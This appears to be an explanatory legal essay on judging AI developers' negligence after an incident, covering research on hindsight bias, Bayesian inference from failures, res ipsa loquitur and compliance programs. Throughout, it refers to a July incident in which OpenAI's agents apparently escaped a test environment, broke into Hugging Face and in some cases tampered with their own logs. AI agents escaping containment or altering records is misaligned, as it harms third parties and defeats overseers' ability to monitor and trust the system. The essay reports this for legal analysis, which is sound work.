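In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski ran an experiment that resembled a negligence trial. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about whether the city of Duluth should employ a drawbridge operator in winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the city should hire the operator if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

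One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The other groups heard nearly the same testimony at a trial, after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. In the planning group, 24 percent (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator, while 57 percent of the trial groups (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one.

The case was fairly close. One witness said the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent, though never as high as the new bridge, so a modest rise in someone's estimate could take it past 10 percent. The groups were also small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 55 percentage points. The students decided alone, and nobody told them that the claimant had the burden of proof.

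Kamin and Rachlinski raise two further doubts. The first is that some students may have decided who should win and then chosen a probability above or below 10 percent to match. Those who held the city liable put the chance of a flood at 18 percent on average, hardly more than the 16 percent given by those in the planning group who wanted the operator. The second is that the planning group may have made the mistake, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. Even then, a city that had made an ordinary, good-faith estimate would have faced a much harsher judgment after the flood.

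LaBine and LaBine studied a danger more like an AI agent, one the defendant could influence but not fully predict. They had 297 community residents read about therapists treating potentially violent patients. Some read that the patient became violent, some read that he did not, and some did not learn the outcome. Those who read that he became violent rated the violence more foreseeable and the therapist's actions less reasonable, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

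Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railway that had been ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track. Some decided whether the railway should comply, without knowing of any accident. The others learned that an accident had happened and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages. Knowing about the accident made a large difference on almost every measure, though the difference in liability judgments was slightly smaller when people took the role of a juror than when they gave a personal opinion.

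Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, used the same railway case and found that 33 percent of mock jurors decided against the railway in foresight and 67 percent in hindsight. The comparison is less direct because the two groups answered different legal questions. But the hindsight group was deciding on punitive damages, which required proof of malice or recklessness, and that stricter test should have made them more lenient.

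### Judges and experts

The evidence about judges is more relevant to California's case against OpenAI, because a judge will decide the state's unfair competition claim without a jury. In a study published in 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges the case of a prisoner who had appealed after a court dismissed his lawsuit and penalised him for bringing it. They told each judge one of three results of the appeal, then asked which result had been most likely. Of the judges told that the appeals court had upheld the decision, 81.5 percent chose that result. Only 40.4 percent of those told that the court had called for a lighter penalty, and 27.8 percent of those told that it had overturned the penalty, said that upholding the decision had been most likely.

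This shows that experienced judges can have the bias, but they were predicting an appeal rather than deciding whether somebody had been careless. Hastie and Viscusi's railway case, which is more relevant, was given to 95 state judges. Of these, 15 percent decided against the railway in foresight and 25 percent in hindsight. The difference was not statistically significant, although Hastie and Viscusi think it would have been in a larger sample.

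The judges' estimates of the risk changed more than their verdicts did. Like the mock jurors, they put the probability of a serious accident almost twice as high in hindsight as in foresight. Yet no judge awarded punitive damages unless the expected loss was at least about 3.6 times the cost of repairing the track. The judges apparently kept to a strict legal test, even though hindsight had raised the probability they used in it. They may not have been typical, because all were about to attend a course in law and economics. Exxon, which had a clear interest in punitive damages, paid for part of the research.

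Psychiatrists reacted similarly. In *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists*, 235 psychiatrists reviewed hypothetical cases of patients with suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Knowing that a death had followed affected their estimates of the risk but not their findings of negligence. The researchers considered this "a somewhat reassuring result", according to *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity*, a news report on the study. It is less reassuring if an expert witness only estimates the risk and others decide whether there was negligence.

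Other studies of judges have had mixed results. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 article by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who found that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence. But when Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich asked about 900 judges whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search, the judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew what the search had found. The law on searches contains many detailed rules, which may have helped the judges avoid hindsight bias. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care has fewer rules to rely on.

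In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) conclude that judges are often excellent decision-makers and sometimes resist errors that affect other people. They also say that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases are skewed by bias or other misjudgment.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the information behind it is the same. It can occur even if hindsight has not changed anyone's estimate of the risk. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes the best-known experiment, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988. They told participants that 8 percent of patients die from a certain heart operation and asked them to rate a surgeon's decision to operate. Participants who read that the patient survived rated the decision significantly more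 favourably than those who read that the patient died. Everyone had the same 8 percent figure, so a mistaken view of the odds cannot easily explain the difference.

The distinction affects how much a developer's records can help a judge. If OpenAI had recorded on 7 July that it put the chance of an escape at 2 percent, a judge would not have to guess what its staff had thought. The judge would still have to check whether that estimate was reasonable, and might still condemn a defensible risk because it turned out badly.

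More serious harm may strengthen the effect. Peters describes a study in which anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases that had gone wrong. When they believed the injury was permanent rather than temporary, their judgments that the care was appropriate fell by 31 percent. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes research in which mock jurors used the severity of an injury to decide whether the defendant was liable, although it should have affected only the damages. But Hastie and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the railway accident caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage. People may react more strongly to the severity of a personal injury than to a larger sum of money. If so, the effect would be weaker for a data breach than for a death.

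### Warnings and alternative outcomes

Peters reviews attempts to reduce hindsight bias. Warning people about the bias, telling them to try harder, or paying them modest sums for accurate answers usually made little or no difference, probably because people do not notice the bias happening and so cannot resist it. Some studies did find less bias when accuracy mattered to the participants.

Making people think concretely about how events could have turned out differently works better. Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. When they had to list one piece of evidence for each diagnosis, the remaining bias was too small to be statistically significant.

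Three other experiments let readers compare people who did not know the outcome, people who knew it, and people who knew it but received some help.

| Experiment | Help given | Measure | Outcome unknown | Outcome known | Known, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995 | Judge warns about hindsight and asks jurors to imagine other outcomes | For the precaution, or for liability | 24% | 58% | 56% |
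| Stallard and Worthington, 1998 | Defence lawyer urges jurors not to second-guess the defendants | Finding of negligence | 29% | 57% | 37% |
| Lowe and Reckers, 1994 | Participants estimate the chances of other outcomes and add one of their own | Rating of an audit, higher is better | 4.91 | 2.97 | 4.21 |

The lawyer's speech removed about 70 percent of the difference and the auditors' exercise about two thirds, while the judge's instruction removed almost none. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that their jurors may have ignored the instruction or not really followed it. Earlier successful experiments had required people to state reasons or evidence for other outcomes, whereas theirs only asked jurors to imagine other outcomes. Their experiment had only about 25 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it does not prove that instructions are useless.

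The lawyer's success is also hard to interpret, because a good defence speech may make jurors more lenient in general, including towards defendants who were careless. Testing this would require giving a similar speech to people who did not know the outcome and seeing whether their verdicts became more lenient too.

Considering too many alternative outcomes can distort judgment. Peters cites a study in which explaining one alternative outcome eliminated the bias, but explaining several produced estimates lower than those of people who had never known the outcome. In a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people who had to think of ten alternatives found it difficult, seemed to conclude that the real outcome had been hard to avoid, and showed more bias. One or two well-supported alternatives are probably enough.

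### Hiding the outcome and splitting the trial

The most reliable protection against hindsight bias is to have people judge the decision without knowing the outcome. The comparison group in most of these experiments did not know it, so the studies also show how experts might judge a decision if the result were hidden from them. An investigator could give outside security engineers OpenAI's records up to 7 July, under another company's name, and ask whether they would restart the tests.

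It is hard to hide the outcome from security engineers, because most have heard of the July incident and might recognise it. The person choosing the records also knows the outcome, and may include the alert of 27 June but leave out 50 false alarms from the same month. The engineers should therefore see all the alerts from that period, or a random sample. They should also see files from other tests in which nothing went wrong, so that they can't infer from the request alone that there was an accident.

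A language model whose training data ended before July 2026 would not know about the break-in either, and an investigator could ask it the same question hundreds of times. But people wrote much of its training data in hindsight, so it may have learned to overestimate how well warning signs predict failure. Before relying on such a model, an investigator should repeat Fischhoff's experiment on it, telling it the outcome in only some runs, and check its estimates against risks with known frequencies.

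Courts can hide part of the outcome by splitting a trial, so that the jury decides liability before it hears about the claimant's losses. Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens tested this with mock juries in 1990. Defendants won more often when the trial was split, although claimants who won received more money. Splitting a trial only partly addresses hindsight bias, because the jury still knows that something went wrong, even if it doesn't know how severe the harm was.

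Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed in 1998 that jurors should sometimes decide which option the defendant should have chosen before learning which one it chose. Peters notes that this works only if both options could have caused the harm that led to the lawsuit. The method might work for a developer choosing between two safeguards with different weaknesses, but it does not work for OpenAI's decision to restart its tests, because nobody would have sued OpenAI over an escape if it had kept the tests switched off.

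### Rules that avoid the estimate

Another approach is to change the question the court decides or the evidence it hears. Rachlinski doubted that any courtroom procedure could remove the bias (*A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, first published in 1998). According to Peters, Rachlinski was more optimistic about two kinds of legal rule. One measures the defendant against a standard that existed before the accident, such as a profession's customary practice. The other keeps evidence of later repairs from the jury, as California's Evidence Code does in negligence cases. *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski, 2000) takes up the wider question of whether the law has ignored such biases or adapted to them.

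SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks has a similar advantage, because a judge can check whether a developer kept a specific promise without estimating how likely an escape was. Hindsight can still affect how the judge reads a vague promise.

These rules have drawbacks. Rachlinski accepts that customs are sometimes unreasonable and recommends looking for reliable ones, but those may be hard to find in an industry as young as AI. A developer's own rule may also be too lax.

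To offset hindsight bias, Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler suggested requiring clear and convincing evidence of negligence, but recognised that this might overcorrect and be unfair to victims. Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen favoured wider use of strict liability, which removes the need to decide whether the defendant was careless, and more safety regulation in advance. A regulator that sets a containment standard before an accident cannot be biased by the outcome, although it may know less about the particular system than a court does later.

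### How far the sceptics are right

Peters accepts that the bias is real but argues that lawmakers should not rush to help defendants because of it. Jurors in real trials hear more evidence than participants in experiments, deliberate together and know that their decision will affect people's lives, all of which might reduce the bias.

Jurors may also start out favouring the defendant. Peters cites a survey in which four out of five respondents thought people were too quick to sue. In another study, defendants won 58 percent of the malpractice cases that their insurer's consultants had classed as indefensible. Verdict counts must be interpreted with care because most cases settle, but older counts may even exaggerate how often claimants win. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* reports that studies based on commercial verdict reports have over-represented wins for claimants, though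 a 2011 comparison found no significant bias in how often they reported liability.

Most injured people never sue. A Californian study found that only about one in ten patients injured by medical negligence made a claim. Peters argues that if careless defendants usually pay nothing, an occasional overly harsh verdict may bring the overall pressure to take care closer to the right level.

This is a good argument against changing the law for everyone, but it helps little in a particular case. A verdict against a careful developer is still unfair even if other developers escaped being sued. Sympathy for doctors, or suspicion of injured people who want money, also may not help a large AI company sued by a state attorney general.

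In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Richard Lempert objects to basing reform on the experiments and disputes Hastie and Viscusi's case against letting juries set punitive damages. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, thinks hindsight bias probably does affect how people judge others, but that researchers have not adequately separated it from the rational use of an outcome as evidence. An accident can reveal something about what the defendant must have known, so some of the difference between foresight and hindsight groups may be justified. This doubt applies least to experiments that gave both groups the same information about the risk, such as the study of the surgeon.

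A decision-maker should expect hindsight to raise their estimate of the risk, but not always to change their verdict. It is most likely to change the verdict when the case is close, the legal test is vague and the accident has a neat explanation.

### A procedure for the decision-maker

The following steps use OpenAI's restart on 7 July as an example. Some steps have better evidence behind them than others, and the procedure as a whole has not been tested as a remedy for hindsight bias.

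1. **List what the staff knew before reading a full account of the accident.** The list should include reassuring information and routine false alarms. Research on how explanations strengthen the bias gives this step indirect support.
2. **Ask people who do not know the outcome to assess the decision.** This has the best experimental support, provided that the choice of records does not give the outcome away.
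3. **If everybody knows the outcome, write down one or two other ways events could have gone, with evidence for each.** The agents might have failed to get out of the rebuilt service, for example, as three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July. Several experiments support this step, but only when people actually do the exercise.
4. **Estimate the probability of an escape, then halve it and see whether the verdict changes.** The railway study suggests halving, because its participants gave almost double the probability in hindsight, but nobody has shown that this is the right correction. If the verdict changes, the decision-maker should look for an estimate from before the accident or a rule that does not require one.
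5. **Decide whether the precautions were adequate before considering the size of the loss or later repairs.** The dangers the staff could have foreseen still count. Experiments with split trials give this step some support.
6. **Apply the same standard to similar decisions that turned out well.** If OpenAI had restarted other tests after a security breach without causing harm, an investigator should ask whether those decisions were also careless. This is a sensible check for outcome bias, but it rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

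## Weighing the failure itself as evidence

A failure is some evidence that the precautions were poor, because poor precautions fail more often than good ones. The more often they fail relative to good ones, the stronger the evidence. It would therefore also be a mistake for a judge to ignore the outcome altogether in order to avoid hindsight bias.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let A mean that the developer's measures were adequate, I that they were inadequate, and F that a failure occurred. P(F | A) is the chance of a failure if the measures were adequate. Then

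P(A | F) = P(A) × P(F | A) / [P(A) × P(F | A) + P(I) × P(F | I)]

Suppose a judge has considered everything except the outcome and is 80 percent confident that the measures were adequate. Suppose also that adequate measures fail in one year in 100, and inadequate ones in one year in ten. Among 1,000 developers like this one, 800 would have adequate measures, and 8 of those would fail within a year. The other 200 would have inadequate measures, and 20 of them would fail. Only 8 of the 28 failures come from developers with adequate measures, so a failure should lower the judge's confidence from 80 percent to about 29 percent. A second, independent failure would lower it to about 4 percent.

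The result changes a lot if even adequate measures fail in five out of every 100 years. Then 40 of the 60 failures come from developers with adequate measures, so the judge should still be about 67 percent confident that this developer's measures were adequate.

Nobody has measured these rates well for frontier AI. Serious failures have been few, developers replace their models every few months, and outsiders seldom know how many test runs produced the incidents they hear about. Two experts who agreed on everything else could therefore reach 29 percent and 67 percent. The ratio between the rates may be easier to estimate. If a judge starts out 80 percent confident that the measures were adequate, the failure alone should lead them to conclude that the measures were probably inadequate only if inadequate measures fail more than four times as often as adequate ones.

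The starting figure has to come from evidence other than the failure, and the formula doesn't account for what the developer knew. An escape may be good evidence that the containment had a serious flaw, but a careful developer might not have been able to find the flaw. Once investigators have established how the agents got out, the judge should consider how likely a careful developer was to leave that weakness, and the fact that the agents escaped adds little further evidence. Inferring from the failure alone that the measures were inadequate is most useful when the records are missing.

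### Why the developer that fails may be no worse

Suppose five developers have equally good safety measures, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure every year. The chance that at least one fails within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. If one does fail, investigators will examine it closely and will probably find faults, but they might have found the same faults at the other four if they had looked.

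Because of this selection effect, a failure is weaker evidence of poor measures, but it is still evidence. If the judge does not know that the five developers are equally good, the one that failed is still more likely than the others to have poor measures. But the judge should also count the years without a failure as evidence of adequate measures. With the failure rates from the first example, the probability that a developer's measures were adequate should be about 49 percent after one failure in ten years, rather than the 29 percent reached by counting only the failure. For each competitor with ten years without a failure, it should rise to about 91 percent.

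### Res ipsa loquitur

Negligence law has long allowed a similar inference. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street, who had no idea why it fell. The court allowed him to recover damages anyway. One of the judges described some accidents with the phrase *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which became the name of the doctrine.

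The Second Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, sets three conditions:

- The event is of a kind that ordinarily does not occur without negligence.
- The evidence sufficiently eliminates other responsible causes, including the conduct of the claimant and third persons.
- The negligence falls within the scope of the defendant's duty to the claimant.

A common older version of res ipsa loquitur requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. In most states, if a claimant meets the doctrine's conditions, the jury may infer negligence but doesn't have to. In California, the doctrine instead creates a presumption of negligence, and the defendant has to produce evidence to disprove or explain it, as Wilkinson writes in the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper.

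The first condition can be read in two ways. *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur* (Kaye, 1979) compares two Oregon cases about patients who were paralysed after surgery. In *Brannon v. Wood* (1968), the court said that a rare injury is not enough, and that negligence must be its more likely cause. In *Dacus v. Miller* (1971), the same court accepted an expert's evidence that the injury would not ordinarily occur if the surgeon took due care. Kaye argues that *Dacus* was wrong because an injury can be rare when surgeons take due care and still usually have an innocent cause. Suppose 10 percent of surgeons are negligent, and an operation injures 90 percent of their patients but 10 percent of other surgeons' patients. The chance that an injured patient's surgeon was negligent is then 50 percent, which is not enough for the patient to win.

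Kaye adds that a claimant's failure to produce direct evidence can be informative. Someone suing over an AI agent has a good excuse for having none until the developer hands over its logs. The inference of negligence should be weaker if the claimant has studied the logs and still can't identify a mistake, and stronger if the developer has the logs and offers no explanation.

Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that a claimant does not have to find a faulty line of code, because modern machines record accidents in enough detail for a court to infer who was at fault. His argument is more convincing for a robot that records its own movements than for an AI agent that may tamper with the record, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

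### Airliners and crab boats

Courts have applied the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur to a commercial airliner that vanished on its way from Alaska to Seattle, but not to a crab boat that sank in good weather. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, explains the difference by comparing how often people make lapses with how often unavoidable accidents happen. An airliner's excellent safety equipment works only if people carry out a huge number of inspections and checks, and sooner or later somebody misses one. A crab boat needs fewer checks and can sink in many ways that are nobody's fault. The safest technologies therefore produce the strongest cases for inferring negligence, and Grady thinks a nuclear meltdown would be an exceptionally strong one.

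Frontier AI has something in common with both. A test environment with alarms, access controls and on-call staff gives people many chances to miss a step. But a new model may also defeat measures that everyone carried out correctly, and nobody knows how often that happens. Until we know, a court should hesitate to infer negligence from an escape alone.

Grady also points out that courts usually treat a single lapse as negligence, however careful the defendant normally is. In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement* (1931), a roller coaster left its track because an employee apparently failed to brake it at a curve. The court considered the failure to brake negligent in itself. A developer with a good monitoring system could likewise be liable because one engineer missed one alarm. Such a verdict would not settle whether the whole system was adequate.

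Some critics call the doctrine strict liability in disguise. Grady replies that an airline can still escape liability by showing that it was not negligent. Kahn and Lopatka (2020), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, object that judges already tell juries they may rely on circumstantial evidence, so a special instruction is unnecessary and may bias jurors towards the claimant. They tested the instruction on three cases, one favouring the claimant, one favouring the defendant and one close. In two of the three, people who received the instruction found for the claimant more often, but the results were inconclusive. They found no evidence that the instruction reduced confusion. This is a reason to doubt the instruction, but it does not undermine the inference from accident to negligence.

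### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a version of this doctrine for AI. If a claimant shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, the case could go to the jury, which could find the developer careless even without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. The claimant would still have to prove injury and causation. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

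He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it behaves much as a person would and the behaviour would be a serious, harmful crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions. He prefers these definitions to a test of exclusive control, because control is little evidence of whether the developer was careless.

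The July break-in would probably count as a malfunction, since a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime. If Hugging Face's losses were of a kind negligence law covers, it could then ask a jury to decide whether OpenAI was careless without first explaining what OpenAI did wrong. The doctrine would not help California in its present suit, which is not for negligence.

Ramakrishnan expects that most victims of such behaviour could eventually find evidence of carelessness. He worries about the cost of finding it, which reduces what they can get in a settlement and may stop them from suing. Expert witnesses are also hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access.

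One objection is that claimants who don't have to prove what went wrong will investigate less, so the public will learn less about how developers manage risk. Ramakrishnan takes this seriously but thinks it unfair to make an injured person bear the burden of informing the public. He also expects claimants to keep investigating, because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. The early suits against OpenAI support this expectation, since many allege in detail that the company rushed its safety testing.

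Ramakrishnan also accepts that his proposal would bring negligence closer to strict liability. This matters most for widely used models. Suppose a very careful developer reduces the rate of some terrible response to one in ten million conversations. Over a billion conversations, the model will give that response about 100 times, and each victim could get a case to a jury. He calls a clear malfunction powerful evidence of negligence, but it is powerful only if careful developers' models malfunction much less often than careless developers' models. The milder version of his doctrine is reasonable because the jury can hear the developer's evidence and reject the inference of negligence. The stronger version is harder to justify before anyone has measured how often each group's models malfunction.

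Courts would also have to decide what counts as a malfunction. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld writes that an airbag has not malfunctioned if it deployed as specified but the passenger was still hurt. But developers usually express AI safety objectives as things to prevent. If a developer specifies only that the model must not help with an attack, any such help could look like a malfunction, however hard the developer tried to prevent it.

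### Repeated incidents

The fall from 29 percent to 4 percent after a second failure depends on the two failures being independent. If both had the same cause, the second may add little evidence. Suppose the original flaw remains and gives a 50 percent chance of another failure, whether or not the developer's other measures are adequate. A second failure then leaves the judge's confidence at 29 percent. Similarly, the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California could be dozens of separate pieces of evidence or the results of a few shared flaws.

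But a repeated failure can show carelessness in another way, because the first one gave the developer notice. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), which Ramakrishnan discusses, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud, emphasising that the bank knew or should have known of a special risk from the employee's past behaviour. A developer that has seen its agents get out once should likewise expect them to try again. A judge therefore needs to know when the developer learned of each incident, what caused it, and what the developer changed before the next one.

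### Near misses and the developer that looks harder

A near miss, in which one safeguard fails and another prevents the harm, is harder to interpret because it shows both a weakness and that the backup worked at least once. On several space shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, hot gas eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttle landed safely each time. Some NASA managers found this reassuring. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. An AI developer whose agents get through the first barrier and are stopped by the second should ask whether the second barrier was designed to stop them or whether they happened not to find a way past it.

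Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could provide much better estimates of failure rates. But the number a developer reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose one developer has 20 near misses a year and detects 90 percent of them, while another has 60 and detects 20 percent. The first reports 18 and the second reports 12, although the second has three times as many near misses.

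Before comparing such counts, an investigator should find out what share of each developer's test runs was monitored and who discovered each incident. An incident that the developer's own monitor caught is partly evidence that the monitor works, whereas one that a victim reported suggests there may be others nobody has noticed.

If judges count every reported incident against the developer, they give developers a reason to look less hard for incidents. To counter this, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that loses a lawsuit over an incident it did not discover and disclose. He doubts that changes to liability alone can solve the problem, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and let independent parties check that they do.

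## Testing a compliance program offered as a defence

A developer blamed for an AI failure will often reply that it had a good compliance program. Courts and prosecutors have judged such programs for decades, usually after an employee paid a bribe, fixed prices or lied to investors despite the program. American criminal and employment law, British law and Italian law have very different rules for deciding whether a program that failed was still adequate.

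### Corporate guilt in the United States

Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule in *New York Central* (1909, summarised by Justia), a case about illegal railway rebates. The company's efforts to prevent the crime are not part of the test.

Judge Browning (1972), in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation*, applied this rule to a company that had forbidden the crime. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, had formed an illegal boycott by agreeing to buy less from suppliers that refused to help fund a convention association. Managers at one hotel twice told their purchasing agent not to take part. He threatened a supplier anyway, because he was angry with its representative. The appeals court upheld the conviction of the hotel's owner, Western International Hotels.

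Browning reasoned that companies press their staff to make profits, so employees are unlikely to take a general instruction seriously if obeying it would cost the company money. The company also keeps the profits from the crime, and outsiders struggle to identify the individuals responsible. He added that the owner could not escape guilt by issuing instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

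Serious enforcement of a compliance program is not in itself a defence. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the federal appeals court in New York held that a company is liable whether or not its program is effective, as Perkins Coie's *Second Circuit Says No Cutback on Corporate Criminal Liability* explains. Ionia ran a ship whose engineers piped oily waste into the sea and left it out of the official record book. MarineLink reports that Ionia argued that its policies prohibited this and that prosecutors should have to prove it had no effective compliance program. A business-friendly legal group supported the company and called its program robust, according to WLF's *United States v. Ionia Management S.A*. The court upheld the conviction and a $4.9 million fine, which Holland & Knight's *U.S. Appellate Court Opinion Has Broad Implications for the Shipping Industry* (2009) describes.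 It did accept that a program may help to show that an employee was acting outside the scope of the job, which is a much narrower argument.

Andrew Weissmann, who once led the government's Enron task force, has argued that a compliance program should be a defence to guilt, because a company that will be guilty whatever it does has less reason to try to prevent crimes. Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that punishing companies regardless of their programs can even discourage monitoring, since a company that looks for crimes will find more that it can be punished for. AI developers have a similar problem with near misses. The main objection to a defence is that a company can easily create a program that exists only on paper, and a jury may not be able to tell it from a real one. Under the American compromise, a program mostly doesn't affect guilt, but it can affect whether the company is charged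 and how much it is fined.

### The Sentencing Guidelines

The criteria come from section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which federal judges consult when they sentence a company. An effective program needs at least the following:

1. Standards and procedures that can reasonably be expected to reduce crime.
2. A board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive who is responsible for it, and a day-to-day manager with adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board.
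3. Reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. Training for everyone from the directors down.
5. Monitoring, audits, regular evaluation of the program, and a way for staff to report problems without fear of retaliation.
6. Incentives to follow the program, and discipline for people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them.
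7. A reasonable response to any crime the company detects, including changes to the program.

The company also has to reassess its risks periodically and adjust the program to them. Failing to follow industry practice or government standards counts against it.

Section 8B2.1 requires the program to be "generally effective", but failing to prevent or detect the offence does not necessarily mean that it wasn't. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guideline Standards for Compliance* (1998) contains a similar rule. This makes sense for a company with tens of thousands of employees, because somebody will eventually break the law under any program. But under the commentary to section 8B2.1, a recurrence of similar misconduct creates doubt about whether the company took reasonable steps.

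The reward for an effective program is a smaller fine. The judge starts with a base fine, which is normally the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table, the company's gain from the crime, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5. It rises if, for example, senior people took part in the crime, and falls by 3 if the company had an effective program. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. With a base fine of $10 million, the ranges are:

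| Credit | Score | Multipliers | Range of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective program | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

The program therefore reduces the range by 60 percent. The saving is proportionally smaller for a more culpable company, whose range falls by only 37.5 percent when its score drops from 8 to 5. Reporting the crime earns more credit than having a program to prevent it, and a company that starts at 5 and earns the full credit for reporting gets no lower range for its program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revises the table of base fines but does not list the multipliers among the tables it revises.

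A company can lose credit for its compliance program even if the program was good. It gets no credit if it unreasonably delayed reporting the crime, and usually none if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. It can still get credit despite the executive's involvement if the compliance staff report directly to the board and were not involved themselves, the program detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company reported it promptly.

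### How few companies earn the credit

Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Only 11 received credit for an effective compliance program. Courts applied the rules on fines to 2,421 of the organisations, partly because those rules exclude environmental and some other offences. The 11 were therefore about 0.5 percent of the organisations that could have earned the credit. None of them had reported its crime to the authorities, and six had fewer than 50 employees. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* lists one more organisation that received the credit in fiscal year 2025, out of 36.

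These figures leave out every company that prosecutors decided not to charge, so they don't show that programs hardly ever help. As an invented example, suppose 100 companies with good programs and 100 with none each have an employee who commits a crime. Prosecutors charge 5 of the first group and 60 of the second, and all 65 are convicted. Fewer than 8 percent of the sentenced companies had good programs, even though a good program cut a company's chance of being charged by more than 90 percent. The real sentencing figures would look much the same if programs had a large effect on charging.

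They do not show that the effect is large, though. Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking a program may contribute to prosecution, because 89.6 percent of the sentenced organisations had no program of any kind. But 70.4 percent had fewer than 50 employees, and small companies seldom have formal programs whether or not they commit crimes. In fiscal year 2021, 58 percent of the sentenced organisations had a program. Measuring the effect on charging would require knowing how many companies prosecutors considered charging and how good their programs were.

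### The Justice Department's three questions

Prosecutors have officially considered compliance programs in charging decisions since 1999. Grilli and colleagues note that a program does not remove a company's guilt but may persuade the Justice Department to defer prosecution or find another way to change the company's behaviour. Under the department's guidance, prosecutors mainly ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith with enough resources and authority behind it, and whether it works in practice.

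According to the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors assess the program both "at the time of the offense" and when they decide whether to charge the company. A company can therefore have an inadequate program when the crime happens, improve it, and get credit for the improvement. This sensibly encourages repairs, but anyone judging the original precautions has to separate the two assessments. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot explain an alert within 30 minutes would count in the company's favour at a charging decision today, but not in an assessment of its precautions on 27 June, when the rule was not in place.

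On the last question, the guidance follows the Sentencing Guidelines in stating that misconduct alone does not show that the program failed. If the program identified the misconduct in time for the company to repair the damage and report it, prosecutors should treat this as a strong sign that the program was working. OpenAI's record on this test would be mixed. Its monitoring tools raised several alerts, which is evidence in its favour, but they apparently missed the break-in itself.

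The 2024 version added questions about AI, according to The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Prosecutors now consider whether a company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses, which human decisions it compares the AI with, and whether it monitors and tests the AI to confirm that it works as intended. They also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct an AI decision that conflicts with its values. The questions are general, but the department published them 22 months before the July break-in, so a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody had raised the subject. The consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance reports that the guidance was still in use in 2026.

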